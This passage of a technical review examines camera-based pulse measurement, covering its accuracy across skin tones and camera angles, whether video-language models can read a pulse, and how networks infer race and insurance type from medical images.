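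Their test can't support that conclusion, because it compared the readings rather than their errors. Software that reported 75 bpm for everyone would have passed. The average error of about 1 bpm is also misleading, because it combines five methods whose average errors ranged from −14 to +15 bpm and largely cancelled out. The standard deviation of the errors is more informative. It was 11 bpm, compared with the 3 to 4 bpm that the methods' inventors had reported. The study is therefore good evidence that the methods did worse outside the laboratory, but little evidence about whether they did worse for people with darker skin.

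Larger gaps also appear in more recent work. *CardiacMamba* (2026) compares methods on 91 people, 14 of whom had dark skin. The difference in error between light and dark skin was 4.97 bpm for CHROM and 2.22 bpm for the neural network PhysNet. Adding radar, which detects chest movement, reduced the difference to 0.26 bpm in the best system. But radar alone, which does not depend on skin colour, still showed a difference of 1.32 bpm. With only 14 people in the dark-skin group, some of the gap probably comes from other differences between the groups.

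Researchers often lack the data to check accuracy on dark skin. In *Demographic bias in public remote photoplethysmography datasets*, Bondarenko, Menon and Elgendi (2025) reviewed 100 studies and found that 26% used UBFC-rPPG and 17% used PURE. Both datasets contain mostly white people, so the very low errors reported on them are little evidence of accuracy on dark skin. Bondarenko and colleagues had to guess skin tones from labels such as "Asian", so their skin-tone proportions are rough.

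Skin tone is also hard to label after a dataset has been recorded. *SAMA* (2026) describes an attempt to calculate it from the pixels of five public datasets. The values depended mainly on exposure and white balance, so light-skinned people in the dimly exposed PURE videos came out as dark-skinned. The study concludes that researchers must measure skin tone during recording, with a colour reference and an instrument.

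### Camera angle, movement, light and compression

Many recordings show a face from the side. Oppelt, Venkata Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Camera Viewpoint Effects on Remote Photoplethysmography*, measured how much camera angle affects the accuracy of pulse readings. They filmed 49 healthy adults with six cameras at once, three roughly in front and three to the side. The participants sat facing forward in soft, even light. Since all six cameras recorded the same heartbeats, differences in pulse or behaviour could not explain differences in error between cameras.

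The researchers tested eight neural networks without retraining them on the new videos. The best one, iBVPNet trained on the PURE dataset, had an error of 1.81 bpm with its best frontal camera and 2.69 bpm with its worst side camera. The camera angle mattered even when people hardly moved. In the clips with the least facial movement, the median error across models was 5.84 bpm from the front and 7.40 bpm from the side.

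In Oppelt and colleagues' study, frontal views gave more accurate readings than side views for most combinations of model and training data. The paper states that this held for every combination, but in its own results, averaged over the three cameras for each view, 4 of the 24 did slightly better from the side. All four were already off by 7 bpm or more from the front. The choice of model and training data mattered more than the angle. From the front, PhysNet's error was about 5 bpm after training on PURE and about 20 bpm after training on computer-generated faces. The study did not analyse skin tone, so it can't show whether a side view makes the skin-tone gap larger.

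Chari and colleagues found a larger error with the camera directly in front (5.24 bpm) than with it below (3.74 bpm). But they used a different phone for each angle, so the difference may come from the phones.

Movement and speech cause larger problems. In the study by Chari and colleagues, simple averaging had an error of 4.05 bpm when people sat still and about 5.8 bpm when they talked, the second figure being inferred from the overall average. Teasley and Poh also trace some of PHRM's largest errors to talking and head movement. Speech moves the cheeks and jaw, which changes how light falls on the skin, and these changes can repeat at a pulse-like rate.

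The type of lighting seems to matter less than whether it changes. Chari and colleagues found similar errors under cool, warm and ordinary room lighting. Dasari and colleagues examined the nine videos with the largest errors and found poor or changing light, rapid movement of the head or camera, or a second person in the picture.

The effect of video compression is harder to assess. Compression saves space by discarding changes that viewers are unlikely to notice, including those caused by the pulse. Laboratory datasets often store uncompressed video, but video calls and social media compress it. Špetlík, Čech and Matas (2018), in *Non-Contact Reflectance Photoplethysmography*, complained that published experiments often left out details of compression, lighting and skin type. Without those details, a low error in one study is a poor guide to how accurate the same method would be on a compressed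 video call.

### From pulse to stress, emotion or deception

Heart rate responds to stress, but also to physical activity and illness. A camera might correctly measure a rise in someone's pulse from 70 to 85 bpm, but that measurement doesn't show whether the person is frightened, is excited or has just climbed the stairs. Inferring a mental state from the pulse therefore requires a second step, which has its own errors.

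Comas, Vera and colleagues (2025) tested both steps on the same people in *CAST-Phys*. The 61 participants watched 18 short videos, then rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt (*valence*) and how alert or calm (*arousal*). A camera recorded uncompressed video of their faces, and body sensors measured pulse, breathing and sweating. The researchers divided each rating into three classes and trained software to predict them.

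The camera measured heart rate with an error of only 1.11 bpm, but features of the camera-derived pulse predicted the right arousal class just 40.7% of the time. Always guessing the most common class would score about 40%, judging by one classifier whose scores match that strategy. For valence, the camera-derived pulse reached 51.1%, about 10 points above such a guess. Both accuracies are the best results from eight types of classifier, so they are somewhat optimistic.

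The software did poorly on arousal partly because it relied heavily on heart-rate variability, and a low error in the average rate does not guarantee an accurate measure of variability. The contact sensor, which times individual beats more reliably, scored 50.1% on arousal.

Better sensors would not solve the whole problem. When Comas and colleagues combined all the body sensors with facial expressions, accuracy rose only to 52.6% for arousal and 54.7% for valence. People also react differently to the same video, and self-ratings are an imperfect record of what they felt. Vedernikov and colleagues did far better when they used pulse features to classify people's engagement in online meetings, but engagement is not emotion, so their result does not show that the same approach would work for emotion.

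Deception is also hard to infer from a pulse, because truthful people may be nervous too when someone questions them. Researchers have tested pulse measurement on the DDPM interviews, in which people tried to deceive an interviewer, but a low error there means only that the software measured the pulse accurately, not that it detected the lies.

Even a perfectly accurate pulse reading might do little to help detect lies. Suppose, as an invented example, that people who lie in an interview have an average heart rate of 85 bpm and people who tell the truth have an average of 80, with a standard deviation of 12 bpm in each group. If the rates in each group follow a bell curve and half the people are lying, the best rule is to classify everyone above 82.5 bpm as lying. This rule would be right 58.2% of the time with a perfect sensor and 57.5% of the time with errors as large as PHRM's limits of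 agreement imply (a standard deviation of about 5.5 bpm), so removing all the camera's error would improve accuracy by less than one percentage point.

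## Whether general-purpose multimodal models can read a pulse

Unlike the systems described so far, which only read a pulse, a video-language model handles a much broader range of tasks by taking in a video and a written question and answering in words. It also receives far less of the recording than those systems do.

### What is left of the pulse when a video reaches the model

Compression has usually already removed some of the pulse signal from the video file. Software then selects a few frames, shrinks them and cuts each one into square patches. An image encoder converts the patches into *tokens*, lists of numbers that the language model processes together with the words of the question.

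Selecting frames damages the pulse signal most. Google's Gemini models receive one frame per second by default, which is too slow to capture a heartbeat, and Google warns developers that fast action may lose detail at that rate. At 72 bpm, the heart completes 1.2 beats between frames, so each frame shows a point a fifth of a cycle later in the beat than the last. The pattern repeats every five frames, so the skin seems to brighten and darken 12 times a minute instead of 72.

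When frames are sampled one second apart, pulses of 72 and 132 bpm produce exactly the same series of brightness values. The first completes 1.2 beats between frames and the second completes 2.2, so both move on by a fifth of a cycle each time and appear as a rhythm of 12 beats a minute. A pulse of 48 bpm completes 0.8 beats and falls a fifth of a cycle short, which gives the same rhythm in reverse. At 60 bpm, every frame shows the same point in the beat, so the pulse can't be seen. A better camera or a larger model can't distinguish 72 from 132 bpm, because the selected frames no longer contain the difference.

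Video sampled at *f* frames a second can generally distinguish all rhythms only up to *f*/2 cycles a second. A pulse of 180 bpm is three cycles a second, so covering rates up to 180 bpm takes more than six frames a second.

One frame a second could still be enough in principle if something else showed that the heart rate was between 60 and 90 bpm, because each rate in that range produces a different slow rhythm, from 0 to 30 cycles a minute. Many people sitting quietly are in that range. But the model would have only a thirtieth of the frames in ordinary video, which makes the random error in the signal about 5.5 times as large (the square root of 30). It would also misread anyone whose heart rate was outside that range.

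Shrinking the frames does less harm, because it averages neighbouring pixels, which pulse software does anyway. *Instantaneous Physiological Estimation using Video Transformers* (Revanur, Dasari and colleagues, 2022) used images of only 36 by 36 pixels. But a general model shrinks the whole picture, not just the face. If the software shrinks the picture to 224 pixels across, a face that fills a tenth of its width ends up only about 22 pixels wide.

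An image encoder cuts each frame into patches, which can still contain the pulse. CLIP ViT-L/14, a widely used encoder, cuts a frame of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 patches of 14 by 14. Averaging the 196 pixels in a patch would reduce camera noise of 2 grey levels to 2/14, or about 0.14 levels, slightly less than a pulse of 0.2 levels. Combining several patches of bare skin would give a clearer signal.

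Whether the tokens also contain the pulse depends on what the encoder learned. CLIP learned to match pictures with their captions, and preserving a tiny change in skin colour does little to help with that. The tokens have enough room for the pulse, since it needs only one number per frame and Gemini uses 66 or 258 tokens per frame, depending on the resolution setting.

Many models encode each frame separately. Even if the tokens recorded the exact skin colour, the language model would still have to detect tiny differences between frames, calculate how often they repeat and convert the result into beats per minute.

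Other video systems compress several frames together with a *video autoencoder*, a network that learns to encode a video as fewer numbers and then rebuild it. The 2025 work on editing physiological signals uses a general-purpose autoencoder to change the pulse in a face video. It adapts the half that rebuilds the video, because ordinary reconstruction degrades the pulse. Part of that loss could happen during rebuilding, so the compressed numbers may still contain some trace of the pulse.

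### The Period-LLM tests

The most direct evidence comes from *Period-LLM*, in which Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) wanted a language model that could handle anything that repeats. They point out that captions in training data rarely include the number of times an action happens. A typical caption might describe a boy doing pull-ups but not how many he does.

Period-LLM's developers trained the model first to count how often a word appears in a line of text, then to count repeated actions such as pull-ups in videos, and finally to estimate heart rates. They compared it with seven older video-language models, released in 2022 and 2023, before and after training those models on the same tasks.

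The older models were poor even at counting clearly visible movements. Their counts were off by an average of 6.2 to 7.7 repetitions before the extra training and 4.6 to 6.1 after it, compared with 3.8 for Period-LLM. A model that counts this badly could fail to report a pulse even if its tokens contained one.

The heart-rate test used V4V, which contains 1,358 face videos of 179 people reacting to staged tasks, such as hearing a joke or taking part in a mock emergency call. Before training on heart rates, the seven models had mean absolute errors of 18.1 to 21.8 bpm. Training reduced the errors to between 17.5 and 20.5 bpm. Period-LLM had an error of 15.1 bpm after training only on text and 13.8 bpm after all its training stages.

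Whether these errors show any ability depends on how they compare with the error from always guessing the same heart rate, which varies widely between datasets. Gudi, Bittner and van Gemert (2020), in *Real-time Webcam Heart-Rate and Variability Estimation with Clean Ground Truth for Evaluation*, found that always answering 75 bpm gave errors from 9.2 to 35.3 bpm in different tests. If heart rates follow a bell curve, the best constant guess is the average, and its mean absolute error is about 0.8 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues don't report the standard deviation of the true rates in their test, but results from other studies of V4V give an upper limit.

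The calculation uses two common measures. The *root-mean-square error* (RMSE) squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root, so large errors count for more. The correlation *r* measures how closely the estimates rise and fall with the true rates, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If the true rates have a standard deviation of σ, estimates with a correlation of *r* can't have an RMSE below σ√(1 − r²). Rearranging this gives:

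σ ≤ RMSE / √(1 − r²)

*Neuron Structure Modeling for Generalizable Remote Physiological Measurement* (2023) describes a specialised pulse network that had an RMSE of 13.79 bpm and a correlation of 0.41 on V4V. The standard deviation of the true heart rates is therefore at most 13.79/√(1 − 0.41²), or 15.1 bpm. Gideon and Stent (2021), in *Estimating Heart Rate from Unlabelled Video*, report the winning entry in a contest on V4V. It had an RMSE of 14.18 bpm and a correlation of 0.47, so by the same formula the standard deviation on the contest's test videos is at most 16.1 bpm. Guessing the same well-chosen heart rate for every video would be off by no more than about 12 or 13 bpm on average.

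A third source suggests a higher baseline. *EVM-CNN* (2022) gives the variance of heart rates in MMSE-HR, another selection of videos from the same research project, as 355.9, which is a standard deviation of 18.9 bpm. A constant guess would have an error of about 15 bpm.

All seven older models had larger errors than a constant guess, by either estimate of the constant guess's error, even after training on heart rates, so they showed no ability to read a pulse. Period-LLM's error of 13.8 bpm falls between the two estimates and is close to both, so it isn't clear evidence of an ability either.

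Another of Zhang and colleagues' results makes an ability to read a pulse less likely. They trained a version of their model on heart rates alone, without the counting exercises, and its error was 15.45 bpm. The version trained only on text, without any heart rates, had a slightly lower error, 15.08 bpm. Counting words can't teach a model about skin colour, so differences of this size may reflect which numbers a model tends to answer with, rather than anything it detects in the video.

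A model that ignores the video can still greatly reduce its error by always guessing a better number. Suppose the true rates average 84 bpm with a standard deviation of 15. A model that always answers 72 has a mean absolute error of about 15.6 bpm. If training teaches it to answer 84 every time, the error falls to 12.0.

A model might also beat the constant guess by estimating heart rate from the situation. One of the V4V tasks causes physical pain and another startles people, and either might raise the heart rate. A model that gave a higher number whenever someone looked startled could do slightly better than the constant guess without detecting a pulse.

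The published figures also contain an apparent mistake. The table lists VideoChat after training with a mean absolute error of 18.32 bpm and an RMSE of 10.77, but an RMSE can't be smaller than the mean absolute error for the same predictions. Zhang and colleagues describe the second measure in their text as a standard deviation, which can be smaller, so the table may have the wrong label. Even so, the discrepancy is a reason not to put much weight on small differences between the models.

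### Did the models receive faces at all?

It isn't clear what the models received in the heart-rate test. Zhang and colleagues state that each video input consisted of 20 frames, which is too few to measure a pulse well. The V4V clips last 44 seconds on average, so 20 frames spread evenly over a clip would be about 2.2 seconds apart, too far apart to distinguish a slow pulse from a fast one. Frames close enough together to follow a pulse of 180 bpm would cover little more than three seconds. A heart beating at 72 bpm beats only four times in that period, and the possible readings would be 18 bpm apart unless the software interpolated between them.

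But the supplement to *Period-LLM* describes a different input, a single image made from each face video and called a spatial-temporal map. Each row follows the colour of one region of the face, and each column represents one moment, so a pulse appears as vertical stripes. In *Neuron Structure Modeling*, such maps cover 256 frames, or about ten seconds of V4V video. At 72 bpm, a map of that length would contain about 12 stripes.

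If the models received these maps, other software had already found the face, averaged the skin pixels and laid out the frames side by side. In that case, the test avoided the frame-rate problem, and the models only had to count stripes. The seven older models' training data also probably didn't include this kind of image, so their failure would be weak evidence about how they would handle an ordinary face video.

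The supplement adds to the confusion with an example in which the model describes a woman's faint smile before giving her heart rate. A map of average skin colours wouldn't show a smile, so the model may sometimes have received ordinary frames as well.

### Working pulse programs also fail on V4V

Even with ordinary video, a failure on V4V would prove little, because established pulse-reading methods also fail on it. Revanur and colleagues tested the POS formula on V4V's validation videos, which are set aside for checking methods during development. POS reads the pulse well when people sit still in good light, but its error on these videos was 17.3 bpm, about the same as that of the best of the seven video-language models after training. In *Neuron Structure Modeling*, the correlation between POS readings and true heart rates on V4V was only 0.04.

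POS can do worse than a constant guess because, when movement hides the pulse, its estimate can fall anywhere from 40 to 180 bpm. Someone who knew POS only from this test would conclude that it can't read a pulse.

| Method | Mean absolute error on V4V (bpm) |
|---|---|
| Seven older video-language models, before heart-rate training | 18.1 to 21.8 |
| The same seven models, after heart-rate training | 17.5 to 20.5 |
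| POS formula, as tested by Revanur and colleagues | 17.3 |
| Period-LLM, text practice only | 15.1 |
| Period-LLM, all training stages | 13.8 |
| Best constant guess (estimated) | 12 to 13, or possibly 15 |
| Contest winner, by Gideon and Stent | 9.2 |

The rows don't all use the same V4V videos, so differences of a few bpm may not be meaningful. For example, the network Revanur and colleagues designed had an error of 10.3 bpm on the validation videos and 13.0 bpm on the contest's test videos.

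One reason for the poor results is that the reference heart rates are unreliable. Kossack, Wisotzky and colleagues (2021) found in *Automatic region-based heart rate measurement using remote photoplethysmography* that these rates often jump by as much as 15 bpm between updates, even though updates come roughly every 10 to 30 frames. In one ten-second stretch, the reference rate varied between 74.1 and 90.6 bpm. Such sudden changes are abnormal in healthy people at rest. Even a method that read the pulse perfectly would appear to make errors when compared with these values.

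The contest's test videos were even harder. Gideon and Stent noticed that about half were much darker than any of the training videos. They could adapt only because their method needs no heart-rate labels, which let them train on the test videos themselves.

Better methods beat the constant guess on V4V, so the videos contain some usable pulse signal. Kossack and colleagues applied POS to the whole face and separately to the forehead, nose and cheeks, then kept the most reliable reading. This reduced the error to 10.5 bpm on the validation videos.

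A fairer test of a general model would start with videos from which simple software can read the pulse, such as those in UBFC-rPPG. If POS measured the pulse in those videos and a general model given the same frames did no better than a constant guess, the failure would be due to the model rather than the recording.

### Giving a language model a pulse detector

A language model can take part in very accurate pulse measurement if another network extracts the pulse from the video. *PhysLLM* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combines a language model with PhysNet, a specialised pulse network. PhysNet produces a pulse wave, and its weights stay fixed while the rest of the system is trained. Other components smooth the wave and convert it, together with features from inside PhysNet, into a form the language model can process.

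A separate vision-language model, LLaVA, looks at one frame from the middle of the clip and describes the face, expression and lighting. A description of poor light may help the system correct the wave, though a single frame can't reveal a heart rate. The language model also receives a description of the task and some statistics about the wave. It uses all this to produce an improved pulse wave, which is compared with readings from a contact sensor during training.

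PhysLLM had an error of 0.21 bpm on UBFC-rPPG, compared with 2.95 for PhysNet alone. Without the description of the frame, PhysLLM's error was 0.61. The comparison with PhysNet may overstate how much the language model helps, because Speth and colleagues got an error of 0.55 bpm from PhysNet on the same dataset, though they may have divided the videos differently.

The type of language model hardly mattered. Xie and colleagues mainly used a version of DeepSeek with 1.5 billion parameters, but the error was as low when they replaced it with GPT-2, a much older model with 124 million parameters (0.19 bpm on UBFC-rPPG and 0.14 on PURE). They argue that training on language is still essential, because the error rose when they substituted Sundial, a network trained on other kinds of time series. This is only one comparison, and the errors in their text (3.35 and 4.05 bpm) don't match those in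 their table (0.92 and 3.22).

PhysLLM's accuracy also depended on familiar data. After training on other datasets, it had errors between 9.95 and 12.2 bpm on MMPD, a harder collection with varied lighting and skin tones. Applying the same ceiling as for V4V to Xie and colleagues' MMPD results suggests that guessing the same heart rate every time would give an error of about 11 bpm, so the whole system may do no better than a constant guess on unfamiliar videos.

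*rPPG-VQA*, a 2026 system for choosing good training videos, divides the work in a similar way. It uses a multimodal language model to rate head movement, lighting and camera noise. Several specialised methods read the pulse, and the system checks whether they agree. The success of such a system is not evidence that the multimodal model could read the pulse by itself, because the designers never gave it that task.

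### Why a negative result expires

The Period-LLM tests covered small models from 2022 and 2023, so they don't establish what models can do in 2026. A negative result also applies only to the frame rate, resolution, instructions and tools that the evaluator used, so it can become out of date even if the model doesn't change.

Frame rate is the easiest of these to change. Gemini samples one frame per second by default, but developers can set another rate with one line of code. If the setting accepts ten frames per second, a 30-second clip becomes 300 frames. At 258 tokens each, that is 77,400 tokens, less than a tenth of a one-million-token context window. The higher rate removes the ambiguity between 72 and 132 bpm, though the encoder may still discard the colour change.

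Gemini 3.8 Flash and several other recent Google models have an "agentic" mode, in which the model decides which parts of a video to load and adjusts the frame rate and resolution to suit the question, so the user may not have to change those settings. The model might load many more frames for a question about someone's pulse than for a summary. An evaluator who tested only summary requests, or only the default mode, could miss what the model does when asked about a pulse in agentic mode.

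Agentic mode also makes tests harder to repeat, because the developer's frame-rate setting works only in the ordinary mode. But the model's response records each time it requested part of the video, so an evaluator can at least check whether it made further requests.

### Reading the pulse by running a program

A model that can write and run code could also measure a pulse by writing a short program that applies POS to the video, so it wouldn't need to detect any colour change itself. Free software for several of these methods already exists, and the method of Kossack and colleagues needs no training data.

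The program would need access to the original file, however. If it received only the frames selected for the model, at one per second, it could not distinguish 72 bpm from 132 bpm either.

An evaluator therefore has to distinguish two abilities. The first is the model's ability to estimate a pulse directly from the frames it receives, using only its *weights*, the numbers adjusted during training. The second is the ability of the whole *system*, which includes the model, its tools and the files it can open. A system might measure someone's pulse to within 2 bpm even though the model alone does no better than guessing the same number every time.

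It may not matter to the person in the video whether the model reads their pulse through an ability in its weights or by running a program, since a stranger can learn their heart rate either way. The two still call for different precautions. A developer can block the program by withholding the original file or restricting what code may do, but neither step affects an ability in the weights. That ability could also influence the model's answers when nobody has asked about a pulse, whereas a program has no effect until the model runs it.

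The program also adds less to the existing risk, because anyone with a face video and some technical skill could already run POS. A chatbot that runs it on request still lets people without that skill take the measurement, and makes it easier to repeat on thousands of videos.

Pulse-editing tools offer a good way to test whether the ability to read a pulse is in a model's weights. An evaluator could make two copies of the same video, one with a pulse of 60 bpm and the other with a pulse of 100. The face, expression and surroundings would look identical, so a model that guesses from age or apparent stress would have no basis for answering differently. If a model's answers followed the edited pulse over many pairs, with no tools available, the model would have to be reading the signal. The evaluator would first need to run ordinary pulse-measuring software on the frames the model receives,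 to confirm that the edits worked and that the pulse survived preprocessing.

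## Race and other hidden traits in medical images

Neural networks have picked up personal traits in medical images from features that doctors don't know to look for, whereas researchers who look for a pulse in a video know what signal to expect. In an early example, Poplin and colleagues (2018) showed that a network could predict a person's sex from photographs of the retina, which eye doctors take to check for disease. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) cite that work as background in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, where they report the more surprising finding that networks can tell a patient's race from X-rays and other scans, although radiologists widely believe this is almost impossible.

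Gichoya and colleagues trained the networks on scans labelled with patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category rather than a measure of genetic ancestry. They used the labels Asian, Black and White. They excluded Hispanic patients, whom the hospitals recorded inconsistently, and groups such as Native Americans, which were too small to analyse.

The study used nine datasets. Three contained chest X-rays of about 209,000 patients at hospitals in Boston, Stanford and Atlanta. Three contained chest CT scans, which show the body in slices, and the others contained mammograms and X-rays of the neck and hand. On images other than chest X-rays, the networks only had to distinguish Black patients from White patients.

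| Type of scan | AUC on new patients from the same dataset | AUC on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.91 to 0.98 |
| Chest CT (whole scan) | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Neck X-ray | 0.91 | – |
| Hand X-ray | 0.87 | – |
| Mammogram (all images of a patient) | 0.81 | – |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The hand result is the least certain because its test set had only about 140 images and another table in the paper gives its AUC as 0.91.

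These networks were trained on race labels, so their success shows that the scans contain information about race, just as PHRM's success showed that face videos contain information about the pulse. It doesn't show that a network trained to find disease also learns to recognise race, or that race affects its diagnoses.

### Ruling out other explanations

A network might recognise race through a confounder such as body build. To test for this, Gichoya and colleagues tried to predict race from the confounder alone, and they checked whether the image networks could still predict race among patients who were alike in that respect.

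Body mass index (BMI) alone gave an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. Within groups of similar BMI, the image networks still scored 0.92 to 0.99. The second result is more convincing because an X-ray shows much more about someone's build than BMI does.

Disease was another possible explanation, since some illnesses are more common in some groups. But diagnoses alone predicted race with an AUC of at most 0.61, and the image network still scored between 0.91 and 0.95 on X-rays with no abnormal finding. However, a network trained on images with an equal distribution of disease scored only 0.75. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set may explain the drop, but the paper's main text doesn't discuss it.

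Black patients have denser bones on average, and bone is bright on an X-ray. The researchers therefore cut off all brightness above 60% of the maximum. The networks still scored 0.96 on the Boston X-rays and 0.95 on those from Stanford, though some bone may have remained visible. On mammograms, breast density and age together gave a score of 0.61, compared with 0.81 for the images. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build scored only 0.65.

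Image quality didn't explain the result either. Networks trained on X-rays from a single machine or hospital site still recognised race. The AUC stayed above 0.95 when images were reduced to 160 by 160 pixels, and above chance at 4 by 4.

The researchers then filtered the images to find out whether the signal was in large shapes or in fine texture, and found that race could be predicted from either. Networks trained on low-pass images, which keep large shapes but blur detail, could predict race until the blurring was severe. Networks trained on high-pass images, which keep fine detail but remove large shapes, could predict it even when radiologists could no longer tell that they were looking at an X-ray.

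Blurring lowered the network's performance more when it had trained on sharp images, with the AUC falling to between 0.64 and 0.72. A network may fail on altered images only because it has not trained on them, so researchers need to retrain it on altered images to test whether a signal has survived the alteration.

The signal also wasn't confined to one part of the chest. In the study's 2021 preprint, *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues divided each X-ray into nine squares and trained networks to distinguish White patients from the rest. Removing any one square left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. Networks that received only one square scored 0.87 or 0.88 for the top row, about 0.81 for the middle row and between 0.60 and 0.75 for the bottom row. The researchers concluded in the published paper that one ninth of the image is usually almost as good as the whole, but these figures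 support that only for the top row.

Gichoya and colleagues could not identify which features the networks used. They ruled out several simple explanations individually and a few in combination, but many weak cues could still add up to a strong one.

### Heart ultrasound and insurance type

Confounders seem to explain much more of the race prediction in heart ultrasound than in chest X-rays. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks that predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos, including videos from another institution. Race prediction was less accurate and did not carry over well between institutions. The study's experiments suggest that the networks predicted race indirectly, by predicting other characteristics that differ between racial groups. The strong results for chest X-rays therefore may not hold for every kind of scan.

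Insurance type is a clearer case of a trait that a network can probably estimate only indirectly, since insurance itself isn't visible in an X-ray. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020), a network predicted insurance type from chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.70. Heat maps of the areas that most influenced the network highlighted the joints and the edges of bones, which change with age. The study suggests that the network may have been using age to predict insurance type. That is plausible in the United States, where most people become eligible at 65 for Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Networks in the same study also distinguished age groups with an AUC of at least 0.90 on two of three datasets.

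Insurance matters for privacy because it can indicate income. But if the network predicts insurance only by estimating age, someone who already knows the patient's age learns nothing new from its guess. The fair baseline is therefore a guess from age and other known facts, not chance (an AUC of 0.5). If the network could still distinguish patients of the same age with different insurance, the X-ray would be adding information beyond age.

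### Whether disease models learn race

Banerjee and colleagues also tested a network trained only to detect disease by replacing its last layer with a probe for race. The probe's AUC was 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.86 for Black patients and 0.84 for White patients. The researchers concluded that disease models probably learn cues related to race and use them in their decisions.

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) showed that this test can't support that conclusion. They ran it on the Stanford X-rays with four networks that had the same design but different training.

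| What the network had trained on | AUC, White | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, in patients of all three races | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, in White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random settings) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on everyday photographs had never received an X-ray, so it can't have learned how race appears in one, yet it did as well as the disease models. Much of the score must come from general visual features and from the new layer, which was trained on race labels. Even a network with random settings preserves some of the information in the original image.

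Training for disease therefore made race little or no easier to recover. This is less reassuring for privacy, because anyone with X-rays labelled by race could turn a general image network into a crude race detector by training one new layer.

Glocker and colleagues also trained a network on disease, race and sex together. It recognised race much better than the probes did, with an average AUC about 0.17 higher, but it detected disease no better than the ordinary disease model. If race had been useful for diagnosis, training the network to recognise it might have improved disease detection. The lack of improvement could also mean that the ordinary model already used all the racial information it needed, but this is less likely because they found that the combined network represented race and disease largely separately.

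They found no strong evidence that disease models use race, but some signs of a connection remained. The models' scores for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, were distributed differently for Black patients, as were their scores for "no finding", meaning a normal X-ray, for Asian patients. Their methods could have missed a weak use of race. Later sections discuss more direct ways to test whether a model uses what it encodes.

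### Differences in how hospitals take X-rays

Gichoya and colleagues argued that the Boston and Stanford hospitals X-rayed all patients in the same places and in the same way, presumably regardless of race. But the view depends on the patient's condition. Patients who can stand usually face the detector, so the X-rays pass from back to front. Staff often X-ray weaker patients from the front with a portable machine. If the share of each view differs between racial groups, the view is a clue to race.

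Suppose 60% of Black patients' X-rays and 45% of White patients' X-rays are taken from the front. A network that guessed race only from the view would have an AUC of about 0.58. The view alone could not explain an AUC of 0.97, but it could contribute to one, along with exposure and other settings.

Lotter concluded in a 2024 paper in *Nature Communications* that such settings influence how AI recognises race in chest X-rays. Lotter also narrowed a gap in missed disease between racial groups by choosing a separate decision threshold for each view, as Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) recount in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. A hospital can apply this correction without giving the software the patient's race, because it knows how it took each X-ray.

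### Why error rates differ between groups

The gap that Lotter narrowed had been a concern since *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* appeared in 2021. Models in that study misclassified ill patients as healthy more often among those who were Black, Hispanic, female, younger or insured by Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. One possible explanation was that the models recognised race and used it as a shortcut.

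Glocker and colleagues found that differences between the patients explained much of the gap. They set their models' thresholds so that 20% of all patients with an abnormal X-ray would wrongly get "no finding". For Black patients, the rate was about 23% at Stanford and 25% in Boston. But Black patients were younger on average, by 5 to 8 years at Stanford, and the models tended to associate youth with a normal X-ray. When the researchers resampled the test patients to balance race, age and disease rates, the "no finding" gap disappeared at Stanford and shrank in Boston.

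However, the models still detected pleural effusion less often in Black patients after resampling, and at Stanford they were also worse at telling Black patients with an effusion from those without one. Errors in the diagnoses used as labels, which resampling can't correct, could be partly responsible.

Error rates can also differ between two groups when a model ranks patients equally well in both. Suppose that scores in one group follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for healthy people and 2 for ill people. In a second group, every score is 0.5 higher. The AUC is 0.92 in both groups, because the shift doesn't change how patients rank within their own group. But if the model classifies everyone above 1 as ill, it misclassifies 16% of healthy people in the first group and 31% in the second. It also correctly identifies 84% of ill people in the first group and 93% in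 the second.

Lotfinia and colleagues found this pattern in 117 chest X-ray models, which they built by combining nine existing image networks with simple classifiers for 13 findings. None had a statistically significant difference in AUC between racial groups within either hospital. At a shared threshold, however, the false-alarm rate differed significantly between groups in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median differences were 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding, respectively.

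The same pattern appeared in 299 other models, including some built on networks trained with racially balanced data and some on a network with random settings. So the difference in false alarms does not depend on a network having learned about race beforehand. The study doesn't establish why scores are higher in some groups. Its statistical tests could also have missed small differences in AUC, since the Boston test set included only 325 Asian patients.

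With these chest X-ray models, a hospital could reduce the gap in false alarms by adjusting the threshold, without retraining. But using a separate threshold for each racial group would require the software to know the patient's race. Camera-based pulse readings have a different problem, because skin pigment weakens the signal itself.

### Corrections that don't carry over to new hospitals

The best evidence that disease models do use demographic shortcuts comes from *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). They trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, covering three diseases and "no finding". For each model, they measured how well a probe could recover age, race or sex, and how much the rate of missed disease differed between groups.

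Models that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger performance gaps between demographic groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age in "no finding" models and 0.71 for race in effusion models. These results are consistent with the models using demographic information as a shortcut, but they don't prove it, because some training settings might increase both the encoding and the gap without one causing the other. Age also helps predict the risk of many diseases, so using it isn't always a mistake.

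Experiments with corrective training give somewhat stronger support. One method penalises a network when a second network can recover the patient's group from its internal activity. Another gives more weight during training to the group with the worst results. When models were trained the ordinary way to detect an enlarged heart, the rate of missed cases differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Both methods could close that gap with little loss in AUC.

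After some corrections, the "no finding" models were fairer but had larger differences between groups in how well their predicted probabilities matched reality. For example, a predicted chance of 30% might be about right for one group and too low for another.

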